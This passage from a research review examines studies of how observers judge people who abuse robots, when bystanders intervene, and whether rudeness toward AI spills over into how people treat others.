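| Average rating of how human it seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Average reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Average reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
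| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The two upright robots made people angrier than the spider did, by more than half a standard deviation. They did not differ reliably from each other in the anger they provoked or in how human they seemed. Guilt followed a similar pattern, but the difference between the humanoid and the spider was not quite statistically significant.

Software that analyses facial expressions detected more anger in people watching the two-legged robot than in either of the other groups. Yang and colleagues connect this with the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that people find a machine eerie when it looks almost human but not quite. Viewers did find the two-legged robot the most spine-tingling. Yang and colleagues suggest that people had no ready-made way to judge an attack on something between a machine and a human, so they had to think harder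 and reacted more strongly.

That conclusion rests on very few facial expressions. The software counted an average of 0.16 per person across the whole sample, so at most about one viewer in six can have shown any. A few expressive people could have produced the peak for the two-legged robot, and viewers' self-reported anger shows no such peak.

The written answers are more informative about how observers judge the person. Many of those who watched the spider lose its legs treated it as an engineering matter and wondered whether the robot would adapt. Their objections were often about the waste of property. People who watched the upright robots wrote about bullying and the attackers. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Others said that the treatment revealed the attackers' moral character, or that they felt ashamed of the human race. The questions Yang and colleagues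 describe were about the treatment of the robot, not the person responsible, so viewers seem to have raised character on their own.

The shift was not complete, because some people in the spider group also worried that cruelty to a machine could lead to cruelty to living things. Yang and colleagues give themes and quotations but hardly any counts, so it is unclear how many people changed the subject from property to character. They also describe the third robot inconsistently. In the 2025 paper, they call it humanoid in the methods, but "animal-like" and four-legged when explaining why viewers compared it with a mistreated animal. In the 2026 paper, they identify it as the Unitree G1, which is humanoid, so an animal shape cannot explain the comparison. One question may have encouraged the comparison by asking viewers how they would have reacted if the victim had been an animal.

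In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues also tested whether moral outlook matters. They scored participants on how much more weight they gave to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, and split them at the median into high and low "progressivism". The type of robot affected both groups in similar ways. The only reliable difference in ratings was that high scorers were more willing to be physically close to the robot. In their written answers about the upright robots, low scorers focused on the attackers' decency, and about 40% of them favoured some legal protection for robots. High scorers also condemned the attackers, but wrote more about what robots might deserve if they became sentient.

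The experiment's main problem is that the kind of violence differed from robot to robot. Someone who methodically removes a robot's legs could be an engineer running a test, as several viewers assumed. People who laugh as they kick a robot over are plainly enjoying themselves. On Sparrow's account, pretend cruelty is a vice because people enjoy it, so the laughter alone could explain why viewers judged the attackers' character. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences in viewers' reactions to how human the robots looked, but to show this, they would need to film the same people doing the same thing to each robot.

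In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) used 16 clips to compare abuse of a human with identical abuse of a robot, and found no significant difference in how moral people considered the two. This suggests that observers' moral judgements depend heavily on what the attacker does, though it does not prove that the victim is irrelevant. In another study, reviewed by Chin, Haring and Kim, people considered the mistreatment of both robots and humans immoral, but associated it less strongly with bullying when the victim was a robot.

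### The man with the scalpel

Condemning an act is different from thinking badly of the person who did it. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, measured both in two online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants. Everyone read about a Dr Richardson who regularly either oiled the circuits of a robot called George or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel, then rated him on 16 statements about how helpful and caring he was in general.

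Readers rated the man with the scalpel as much less helpful and caring. What he did to the robot accounted for about 36% of the variation in these ratings in the first experiment and 22% in the second. In the first story he envied the robot's creator, so readers might have blamed him for attacking a rival's property. In the second he had created the robot himself and was bored with maintaining it, and readers still judged him harshly.

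Few readers believed that George could suffer. Average agreement that it could feel pain stayed below 3 on a seven-point scale in every condition, though it was slightly higher when Dr Richardson stabbed the robot. This rise is known as the "harm-made mind" effect, in which people who see someone deliberately hurt a thing become more inclined to see it as a victim with feelings. But among readers who gave similar answers about pain, those who had read about the stabbing attributed less of a mind to George overall, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. As one explanation, Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people react to the harm at first, then reason the reaction away by telling themselves that George is only a robot.

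George could detect and display emotions in half of the stories. This ability did not reliably change how wrong the stabbing seemed. In the second experiment, though, readers gave Dr Richardson more credit for looking after a robot that displayed emotions (3.40 out of 5) than one that did not (3.06). As in the later experiment by Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, people seem more willing to give others credit for being kind to robots than Sparrow expected.

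Both experiments compared cruelty with kindness and had no neutral version, so some of the gap may reflect praise for the kind behavior. Wieringa and colleagues also point out that people may dislike harmful acts whatever the target. A comparison story in which Dr Richardson stabs a sofa out of boredom would help to show how much it matters that the target is a robot.

### Rude customers

The experiment closest to the café tested rudeness rather than violence. Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, asked 24 students at a Swedish university to sit at a coffee table with a researcher playing another customer. Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, served them both. Each student sat through four scenes, covering every combination of a polite or rude customer with a polite or rude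 robot. In one, the customer said the coffee "looks like brown water", and the robot suggested that other guests were probably better customers.

The students rated the polite customer's behaviour 4.87 out of 5 for social acceptability and the rude customer's 1.65. When the robot was polite, their own comfort averaged 4.21 if the other customer was polite and 3.17 if the customer was rude. It fell to 2.38 when both the customer and the robot were rude.

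Students thought the robot's rudeness was partly justified when the customer had been rude, rating it 3.21 out of 5 for being justifiable, against 1.87 when the customer had been polite. They rated the customer's rudeness slightly less justifiable when the robot was rude (1.79) than when it was polite (2.00). This may be because the robot always opened with a neutral offer of refreshments and the customer was the first to be rude, so even the customer who met a rude robot had started the quarrel.

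Afterwards, Kaptelinin and colleagues asked the students what they thought in general of people being rude to a rude robot. Twenty of the 24 were mostly against it, though 12 said it could be understandable or even acceptable to some extent. Their main objection was the effect on other people and on the rude person. One wrote that "there are still people around to hear the interaction" and that they would conclude the speaker was not a nice person. Another thought that doing it often enough would make it a habit. This is close to Kant's argument and to norm leakage.

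The students may have already known these arguments, since the role-play was part of a master's course in human-robot interaction. They also knew they were in a role-play, and seeing all four scenes made the contrast between polite and rude obvious. Still, this is better evidence about ordinary rudeness than a video of people kicking a robot, because the students had to sit through the scenes in person.

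A larger survey suggests that disapproval extends to AI without a body. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, presented 589 US adults with a random selection from 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each person rated 12 of them from 1, completely unacceptable, to 7, completely acceptable, so about 70 people rated each item. These are some of the averages:

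| Treatment of AI | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| Apologising to an AI after giving it confusing instructions | 5.25 |
| Shutting down an AI that says it is conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 |
| A business requiring staff to treat AI as courteously as colleagues | 4.45 |
| Being consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant | 2.82 |

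People rated thanking an AI the most acceptable of the 100 items, ahead of every practical use of the technology. They were less comfortable with an employer requiring courtesy, which 65% called unnatural.

People considered it more acceptable to switch off an AI that asks to continue existing than to keep insulting Siri or Alexa, so concern for the machine is unlikely to explain their disapproval of rudeness. Eriksson and colleagues see a conflict between courtesy towards AI and a wish to keep control over it. The two are easier to reconcile if people regard rudeness mainly as bad conduct by the user, as many of the Swedish students did.

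Eriksson and colleagues asked about actions rather than the people who perform them. Nobody seems to have shown people a chatbot conversation and asked what they think of the user. Research on rudeness also doesn't cover the blunt style of most of the Claude conversations described earlier. A colleague who glances at someone's screen will usually see a command without "please", and none of these studies measured how people react to that.

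### Whether the judgement is accurate

Observers who infer bad character from robot abuse are making a testable prediction. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, tested it on Twitter, using the accounts of two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia. They picked 20 people who had sent one of the robots an abusive message and 20 who had sent a non-abusive one. "Abusive" covered sexual and racist remarks, threats and insults such as calling the robot stupid. They then collected each person's 50 tweets closest in time to that message and counted the abusive ones.

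On average, 15% of the tweets by people who had abused a robot were abusive, compared with 3% for the others, a large difference (d = 1.07). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had abused a robot would have the higher share of abusive tweets roughly three times in four. An observer who judged people by a single insult to a robot would therefore do better than chance but make many mistakes.

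Because the tweets came from a short period, we can't tell whether people who insult robots are hostile by temperament or were in a bad mood that week and took it out on everyone, including robots. The people in the café queue can't tell either. If the customer is having a terrible day, the insult is a poor guide to how they will behave next month.

Strait and colleagues also studied only 40 people, on a platform where strangers are often rude to each other, and measured only what they wrote. Viewers in Yang and colleagues' experiment predicted that someone who bullies a machine might bully a child, a bolder claim than abusive tweets can confirm. Strait and colleagues' study also cannot show that abusing robots makes anyone worse, but it does support Darling's suggestion that robot abuse may be a warning sign.

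### What a short video leaves out

None of these experiments asked participants how they thought most people treat robots, or what most people would approve of, so they provide no evidence on whether watching changes a social norm. A viewer who is furious with the people kicking the robot may still believe that this is how people treat robots. Anger might make the scene easier to remember and so strengthen that belief.

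Participants also had nothing to do but watch, and they then answered a questionnaire. In a real queue, some people would be looking at their phones, and others would notice the insult but form no opinion of the customer unless asked. An experiment like this can show what people conclude when they think about the scene, but it can't show how often they would think about it in everyday life.

People's judgments also depend on whether they are asked about a particular robot or about robots in general. Most of the Swedish students found it somewhat understandable that a particular robot answered a rude customer rudely. But when asked whether robots in general should be rude to rude people, most of the same students were against it, often because robots have no feelings to hurt. Kaptelinin and colleagues suggest that people respond to a robot in front of them more like an agent, and remember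 that it is a machine when they reflect. Answers to general questions, such as those in Eriksson and colleagues' survey, may therefore be poor predictors of how people react in the moment.

A video is somewhere between the two, since viewers see a particular robot but are not in the room with it. According to The Verge, it was unclear whether Rosenthal-von der Pütten's results would change with a Pleo in the room, or how feelings would develop over time. Each of her participants saw one violent clip of the robot. Someone who works in the café and hears customers swear at the machine every day might become more irritated with the customers or stop noticing.

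Viewers can also feel sorry for a robot at no risk to themselves, whereas confronting a stranger is awkward and sometimes risky. In the study of bullying that Chin, Haring and Kim review, people were less likely to intervene for a robot than for a human, even though they considered both kinds of mistreatment wrong. To find out what people would actually do, researchers need an incident that participants believe is real.

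## Staged mistreatment: when people in the room step in

Researchers can stage the mistreatment of a robot using a confederate, a member of their team who poses as an ordinary participant. The confederate and one or more real participants do a task with the robot. Following a script, the confederate insults the robot or pushes it around, and the researchers record what the others do or ask them about it afterwards. Participants sitting at the same table can object or move the robot out of reach, whereas the viewers in Yang and colleagues' video experiment could only say how angry they were.

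### Insulting a robot and insulting a laptop

*This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people see the same insults differently when the target is a robot rather than a computer. Groups of three or four people, plus the confederate, imagined they had been shipwrecked and chose five of ten items to take on a life raft. The confederate then read their choices aloud to a note-taker, which was either Nao, a small humanoid robot, or a laptop showing a similar face. A hidden operator controlled both machines and made them get the third and fifth items wrong.

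In half the groups, the confederate corrected the mistakes neutrally. In the other half he rolled his eyes, spoke to the machine as if it were slow, called it stupid and occasionally looked round the table for agreement. Carlson and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 80 people, 20 in each of the four conditions.

Participants rated how much the machine had been mistreated on a scale from 1 to 7, with mistreatment defined as behaviour meant to damage, insult or belittle. Ratings differed between the conditions (F(3,76) = 14.96, p < 0.001) and were higher when the confederate insulted the robot than when he insulted the laptop (p < 0.05). A yes-or-no question, asked before the definition, gave a weaker result (p = 0.058). Participants also felt more sympathy for the insulted robot, though only mildly. Those who had seen the confederate insult the robot thought it more capable of emotion,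 which resembles the "harm-made mind" effect in the experiments about Dr Richardson and his scalpel.

When the robot note-taker apologised, it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears. The laptop could not do this, so some of the sympathy may have been a response to the gesture rather than to the robot having a body. Women also made up 75% of the group that saw the robot insulted, compared with 55% of the whole sample. Carlson and colleagues found no reliable difference between men and women in the robot conditions, but with so few men they could easily have missed one.

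The robot's size also seems to matter. *Too big to be mistreated?* (Lucas, Poston and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up from the same laboratory, compared the Nao with Baxter, a much larger robot. Insults made people more sympathetic to the Nao but not to Baxter.

Carlson and colleagues asked people what they thought of the scene but did not report whether anyone objected to it. Their experiment therefore helps answer the first two questions about the café, on feelings and judgements, but not the third, on whether anyone steps in.

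### Setting the robot upright

In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) filmed 48 participants. Each sat with a confederate and Cozmo, a small toy robot that makes wordless sounds and can look happy, sad or angry. They first played a tapping game, which the confederate lost on purpose so that his later bad temper would seem natural. Then the two people took turns answering tests on Braille letters, and the experimenter left the room, supposedly to avoid distracting them.

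The confederate got many answers wrong and blamed the robot. In the first round he only insulted it, with remarks such as "stop looking" and "stupid toy". In the second he also lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and finally knocked it over.

Tan and colleagues varied how the robot responded to answers and to abuse. An "empathetic" robot looked happy when either person answered correctly and sad when they did not, while an "indifferent" one did not react to the answers. When the confederate abused it, the robot either did not react, looked sad and then shut down for 15 seconds, or showed sadness in the first round and anger in the second. There were eight people in each of the six conditions.

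None of the 48 people told the confederate outright to stop, but 27 discouraged him more mildly, for instance by asking, "Does it really bother you that much?" After he knocked the robot over, 45 people set it upright: 38 did so in front of him, after about seven seconds on average, and seven waited until he had left.

Whether the empathetic robot got more help depends on the measure:

| | Empathetic robot (24 people) | Indifferent robot (24 people) |
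|---|---|---|
| Moved the robot during the task | 4 | 12 |
| Average number of comments about the abuse | 0.79 | 1.71 |
| Said afterwards that they had intervened | 17 | 10 |

The difference in moving the robot was statistically significant (p = 0.03), while the difference in comments was not (p = 0.075).

Tan and colleagues suggest that the measures diverge because the robot had a different role in each case. The indifferent robot contributed nothing to the test, so people felt free to move it somewhere safer. The empathetic robot was taking part and needed to be upright, so people may have been more likely to see setting it upright as an intervention. This explanation fits the participants' answers, which show confusion about what counts as intervening. Of the 21 people who said they had not intervened, 19 had set the robot upright and nine had made at least one discouraging comment. Of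 the 27 who said they had intervened, ten had not spoken up, touched the robot or moved it during the abuse.

The self-reports are also weaker evidence than they look. Tan and colleagues analysed them with a chi-square test and got p = 0.042. Fisher's exact test, which they used for the data on moving the robot, suits small samples better and gives about 0.08. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that an empathetic robot attracts more help.

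The robot's response to abuse affected people's feelings more clearly than their actions. They rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 out of 7 when the robot shut down, against 5.13 when it reacted emotionally and 5.06 when it ignored the confederate, although his script was the same each time. They were also more distressed by the shutdown than by the emotional reaction (5.71 against 4.46). But the number of people who intervened did not differ reliably. Tan and colleagues think the robot that reacted angrily may have looked able to defend itself. It also annoyed people, and a few said they had stepped in because of its noises.

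People may set a robot upright for reasons other than moral concern. When people explained why they had done so or intervened, 18 answers mentioned feeling sorry for the robot and 11 said that the abuse did not seem right. But 14 were about wanting the robot to work, 10 about the good of the experiment, and 9 about avoiding damage, including one from someone who did not "have robot repair money". Many people would also pick up a lamp that a stranger had knocked over, so a condition with a lamp or a switched-off Cozmo would have shown how much of the help was tidiness.

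Setting a robot upright also shows disapproval less clearly than a rebuke does. If a customer quietly puts the café robot back on its feet, others in the queue may think the customer only wants to be served.

### Sad robots and indifferent robots

Joe Connolly, Viola Mocz and colleagues at Yale (2020) tested with 30 participants whether other robots could prompt people to help a mistreated one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, each participant built structures from wooden blocks with a confederate and three Cozmo robots. The yellow robot kept making mistakes, and the confederate called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. After each attack, the yellow robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds.

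In one condition, the other two robots did not react. In the other, they turned towards the yellow robot and looked sad, and the researcher remarked that they "looked sad for him".

Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. Connolly and colleagues counted both strong interventions, such as blocking the confederate or saying "Don't do that", and weak ones, such as touching the robot afterwards to check it was all right. According to the Yale Daily News, some people told the confederate to stop, which nobody had done in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Others changed how the group worked so the robot would not provoke more abuse.

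Yet the sad robots did not make people feel more empathy for the yellow one, or think that it had suffered more mistreatment. Connolly and colleagues told IEEE Spectrum of three possible explanations:

1. People felt empathy without realising it, so the questionnaire missed it.
2. The sad robots made it more obvious that the confederate was working against the group, and people find it easier to confront an outsider.
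3. The indifferent robots made ignoring the abuse look like the group's norm, and people conformed by doing nothing.

Under the first two explanations, the robots' sadness increases helping, whereas under the third, people would have helped anyway and the robots' indifference held them back. Connolly and colleagues compared sad robots only with indifferent ones, so either reaction could have produced the difference. Marynel Vázquez, who led the research, told Yale Daily News that the researchers did not know which psychological mechanism was at work.

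A third condition could separate these readings. The other two robots would still be on the table but visibly switched off, so nobody could take their stillness as a reaction.

| If... | Sad robots | Switched-off robots | Indifferent robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| sadness prompts help | More help | Less help | Less help |
| indifference discourages help | More help | More help | Less help |
| both happen | Most help | In between | Least help |

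Removing the two robots would be a worse test, because it would also make the group smaller. Tan and colleagues' one-robot experiment can't serve as the missing condition, because it used a different task, different abuse and a different definition of intervention.

The remark about the robots looking sad needs its own control, because people may speak up after hearing someone else comment on the abuse, regardless of what the robots are doing. To test this, the researcher could make a similar remark about the yellow robot while the other two robots ignore it.

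Other evidence makes it plausible that watching robots can change what people consider normal. In an online experiment, *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (2024) found that seeing people and robots help each other shifted participants' beliefs about whether helping robots is the norm, and made them feel more obliged to do it. The sense of obligation rose more when they saw robots giving help than receiving it. This bears on the fourth question about the café, which the video experiments did not address. However, the study concerned help with deliveries, and people don't always do what they feel obliged to do.

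Onlookers can also copy the abuse. In a pilot for the Yale experiment, the yellow robot knocked down a structure that the two people had built, and one participant watched the confederate abuse the robot and then mildly mistreated it too. Connolly and colleagues then made the robot's mistakes less serious. This is only one case, but it suggests that their main result depends on the robot being only a minor nuisance. Customers may be slower to defend a café robot that has just spilled soup on them. Hanyang University ERICA's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* publicises a paper by Tae-Shik Gong that allows for both reactions in customers, one through empathy and the other through imitation.

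Vázquez advises companies to have robots look sad and shut down for a few seconds when mistreated. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this makes abuse more noticeable, but don't yet show that it gets people to intervene.

When robots try to recruit strangers, some people don't help because they don't realise that help is needed. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) describes a large white robot that got stuck on the street and displayed, behind a peephole, what it was uncertain about. Nine passers-by who walked on said they had not realised that it needed help. Another nine had realised but were indifferent, and three felt unqualified to deal with it. Some of those who looked inside then felt sorry for the robot, and some people were guided by what others were doing. Nobody was abusing this robot, so helping it did not risk a quarrel.

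### Why people stay out of it

People who do nothing do not necessarily approve. In Tan and colleagues' study, 21 people said they had not intervened. Five of them saw no need to ("just a toy"), five thought it was not their place to tell someone how to treat an object, and three did not want to correct a stranger. One feared being judged for caring about a robot, and one assumed someone else was watching. In the Yale experiment, six people saw no need to intervene because the robots had no feelings or would not break. Five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the confederate, and two worried about disrupting the task.

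Across the two experiments, reluctance to confront the other person was at least as common as a belief that nothing was wrong. Other people in a café queue can't tell why a bystander doesn't step in, so they may mistake fear of confrontation for approval.

None of the reasons reported from the Yale experiment mentions the other robots. This is only weak evidence against the idea that indifferent robots set a norm, because people often don't notice what has influenced them.

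Tan and colleagues think indirect objections let everyone avoid embarrassment. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes object indirectly by making a joke. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) describes a man who wanted a robot to stop dancing. A bystander told him he was disturbing the robot, and the man laughed.

### One onlooker or six

People are less likely to help when others are present, a finding known as the bystander effect. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let students overhear what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. According to the textbook chapter *Bystander Apathy*, 85% of the students who thought they alone could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening.

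Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. Barleben and O’Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review that made 56 comparisons. In 48 of them, people helped more often when alone than in groups. About 75% of people helped when alone and fewer than 53% in groups. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation.

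The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when a perpetrator was present. The Psychologist reports an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of people went to help if they were alone and 6% if someone else was with them. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and are more alarmed by it. Swearing at a robot involves a perpetrator but hardly looks like an emergency, so it is unclear from this research how strong the effect would be in the café.

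In both Tan and colleagues' experiment and the Yale one, the participant was the only person present apart from the confederate. Research on human victims predicts that people help most in this situation, because nobody else can take responsibility. Carlson and colleagues put several people in the room but did not measure intervention. The high rates of helping that Tan and colleagues found may therefore not apply to a queue, where several people are present.

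The chance that someone steps in can be higher in a group even when each person is less likely to act. Suppose a customer alone with the abuser would speak up half the time, and each person in a queue of six would do so 20% of the time. If the six decided independently, the chance that at least one of them spoke up would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. In reality the six would influence each other, which could raise or lower that figure.

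In real conflicts between people, someone seems more likely to step in when more bystanders are present. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of 16 bystanders. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. But those conflicts had human victims, and many people would not regard an insult to a robot as a conflict.

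The closest recent test with robots is *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* by Liu, Korbanka and colleagues, which reports two preregistered experiments with 401 and 616 people. Participants were less willing to help a robot in need when bystanders were present. The second experiment used videos and added a human victim for comparison. Bystanders reduced willingness to help by about the same amount for the robot and the human, though overall willingness to help each may still have differed.

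Both experiments took place online. A reader who reviewed the paper on PREreview points out that participants in the first experiment had to imagine walking through a technical institute. The reader also notes that women outnumbered men by more than two to one in both experiments, and that the second recruited psychology students, who may well have heard of the bystander effect and guessed the experiment's purpose. Liu and colleagues studied robots that needed help and did not stage any abuse.

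### Small groups and suspicious participants

The staged experiments had few participants. If half the people in one condition intervene, an experiment with 15 people per condition can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 40 percentage points. Small experiments that find a difference also tend to overestimate it. The Yale result is therefore a reason to run a larger experiment, but it doesn't reliably show how much sad robots increase intervention.

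Carlson and colleagues recruited in university libraries, and most of their participants were between 18 and 25. Tan and colleagues used flyers and a website and got a wider range of ages, with an average of 31.5, but all their participants had grown up in the United States.

Some participants also doubted the set-up. One in Tan and colleagues' experiment suspected that the confederate belonged to the research team, and another did not step in because the study was about how people interact with robots. Suspicion could also make people more likely to step in, if they guess that the researchers hope to see them help. Several of Carlson and colleagues' participants found the confederate's behaviour strange, although only one worked out that he was a confederate.

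Because the confederate was following a script, these experiments cannot show whether intervening works. Tan and colleagues cite observations of primary-school children in which intervention by other children stopped more than half of bullying episodes. A man calling a toy robot stupid might be easier to stop than a school bully because he has less at stake, or he might resent the interference more because he thinks he has done nothing wrong.

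Between 2024 and 2026, no one seems to have published a larger repeat of the staged-abuse experiments or a version with a robot that runs on a language model. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* describes a related study of software agents, which used the virtual ball-tossing game Cyberball, but the researchers caution that people normally deal with such agents in speech or writing. Unlike Cozmo, which communicated in wordless chirps, a robot that could hold a conversation might ask one person in the queue for help, making it harder for that person to assume that someone else will act.

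## Experiments on whether conduct towards AI carries over to people

Kant's argument, extended to robots, predicts that swearing at a café robot will make a customer harsher towards a human waiter too. Researchers have looked for this carry-over with a survey, short chatbot tasks and games played for money. Most of their participants dealt with an AI themselves, so the results apply more to the customer than to people watching from the queue.

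### A survey that found no link

In the earliest study, *Thank You, Siri* (2019), Burton and Gaskin surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. They had expected the way people treat assistants to affect how they treat each other. Instead, they found "little reason to worry about adults becoming ruder", according to Brigham Young University's announcement *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). They attributed this to adults not seeing enough of a person in the assistants of the time.

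A survey of this size can rule out a strong link. A sample of 274 would detect a true correlation of 0.17 or more, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, at least 80% of the time, but it would often miss a weaker one.

A single survey also compares people at one moment, so it can't show whether anyone has changed. If assistants had made all their users slightly curter, the survey would have missed the effect because it compared people who were equally affected. The comparison is also weak if nearly everyone is terse with Siri, because there are few courteous users to compare them with.

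A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because an irritable person may snap at both voice assistants and colleagues. Strait and colleagues found that people who abused robots on Twitter were more abusive in their other tweets, but leaving out "please" when asking Siri for the weather is much weaker evidence of hostility than threatening a robot.

Burton and Gaskin studied young adults, whose habits are largely formed. They expected stronger effects in children and with more expressive machines, such as Vector, a small robot with animated eyes. Assistants in 2019 mostly carried out single commands, so the survey also does not show what happens when people talk at length with a chatbot.

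### An AI partner compared with a human one

Experiments decide at random who deals with an AI, so that differences in temperament don't bias the comparison. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, ran two such experiments with 1,261 participants in total. Each participant spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. In fact everyone worked with GPT-4, with slightly different instructions so that "Alex" would write more like a person. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", by another supposed participant called Taylor, from 1 to 10.

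People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings (d = 0.24 in the first experiment). In the second experiment, d was 0.24 when participants believed Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when they believed only the researchers would.

These effects are small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who worked with the "AI" would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. This figure assumes that ratings in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The groups differ by 0.24 standard deviations, and the difference between two randomly chosen people varies √2 times as much as one person's rating, so 57% is the share of a standard normal distribution below 0.24/√2, or 0.17. The partner's label explains between 1% and 2% of the variation in ratings.

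An effect size of 0.24 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12. The earlier survey had 274 people, and a survey of that size would fail to detect such a correlation roughly half the time. The survey and the experiments therefore don't contradict each other.

Tey and colleagues also analysed what participants typed to their partners. With the AI, participants were about half a standard deviation more demanding, treated the partner more as a means to an end and expressed less warmth. They also asked it for more captions and wrote fewer themselves. But they were no less polite to it, and they still became harsher judges, which is some evidence against the idea that dropped courtesies are what spread.

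Tey and colleagues conclude that the demanding attitude carried over into the next task. The difference between the groups does not show this, because the people who were most demanding with the AI may not be the ones who judged Taylor most harshly. Another possible explanation is that the AI group had seen more captions from their partner, so Taylor's pun had more competition. A separate sample of 946 people found the two groups' captions equally funny, which suggests that the AI group had not seen better captions, but it could still have seen more. The researchers did rule out the explanation that people who had just met an AI suspected Taylor of being one too, since both groups were equally suspicious.

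It is also unclear which group changed, because every participant had a partner before rating Taylor's caption. Working with an AI may have made people harsher, or a few minutes with "Alex" may have made them kinder to the next stranger. If Alex made people kinder, a chatbot that replaces a human colleague would remove that benefit, but a chatbot that helps someone who would otherwise work alone would not.

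Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more in any round by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Participants first played ten rounds with a simple program, described to them as either a robot or a person, and then ten more with another participant.

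In the first experiment, playing with a "robot" roughly halved the odds of cooperating with the human partner afterwards (an odds ratio of 0.48). In the second, the odds ratio was 0.74. At these ratios, someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time would cooperate 32% and 43% of the time, respectively.

The second figure is more reliable. In the first experiment, people who had played with a robot were more likely to doubt that their next partner was real, which may have made them cooperate less. Harrell and Traeger also paired people whose first partners had behaved identically, so two players who had both met a selfish robot could reinforce each other's mistrust. When they paired people regardless of their earlier games, the difference in suspicion disappeared and the carry-over shrank but remained.

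The researchers suggest that lower empathy explains part of the effect. Participants in the second experiment who learned that they would play with a robot reported less compassion for their partner and made less effort to see things from its side. People who reported less empathy for the first partner also cooperated less with the second. Controlling for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy accounts for some of the effect at most. The researchers did not manipulate empathy, so something correlated with it could be responsible.

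The habit explanation fits these results less well. If people became uncooperative by practising on the robot, comparing people who had cooperated equally often in the first ten rounds should remove most of the difference. Harrell and Traeger made this adjustment, and the difference remained. The adjustment is imperfect because the robot label had itself changed how people played, and adjusting for an effect of the treatment can distort the result. Still, the result suggests that some of the carry-over comes from how people think about their partners rather than from habit.

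As in the caption experiments, no group went straight to the human partner. Both sets of experiments therefore show that people treat a stranger less well after an AI partner than after a human one, but not that they treat the stranger less well than they would have with no earlier partner.

### Blaming ChatGPT and praising it

Participants in those experiments chose how to treat the AI. To test whether mistreating a machine makes people treat others worse, researchers have to tell some participants to mistreat it. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, did this with Americans who supervise others at work.

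Participants asked ChatGPT to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked it whether the company should warn customers even if doing so risked the company's collapse. The researchers randomly assigned each person a tone to use when asking ChatGPT to improve its answers. One group told it to feel ashamed of its work, another told it to be proud, a third expressed anger and a fourth stayed neutral. All participants then wrote to Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had admitted forgetting a testing step before a product launch.

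Two raters who did not know which group each writer had been in scored 151 of these emails from 1 to 5. To catch people who had a chatbot write the email, the researchers had hidden an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious" and discarded 19 replies that contained it.

| Rating of the email to Jamie | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
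| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The gap in negative emotion is about 0.7 standard deviations, much larger than the effect on Taylor's ratings, but this experiment was much smaller. People wrote fairly mild emails even after blaming ChatGPT, since 1 on the scale means no negative emotion.

The only reliable difference that Bernays and colleagues report in the emails is between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it. They conclude that people write in a more hostile tone after blaming ChatGPT, but the difference could also arise because praising it made people gentler with Jamie. If people who stayed neutral wrote emails averaging 1.4 for hostility, blame would account for nearly the whole gap, and Kant would have some support. If the neutral average were 2.2, blame would have made no difference, and praise would account for the gap. An average in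 between would mean that both tones mattered. Showing that blame does harm would require a reliable difference between the blame and neutral groups.

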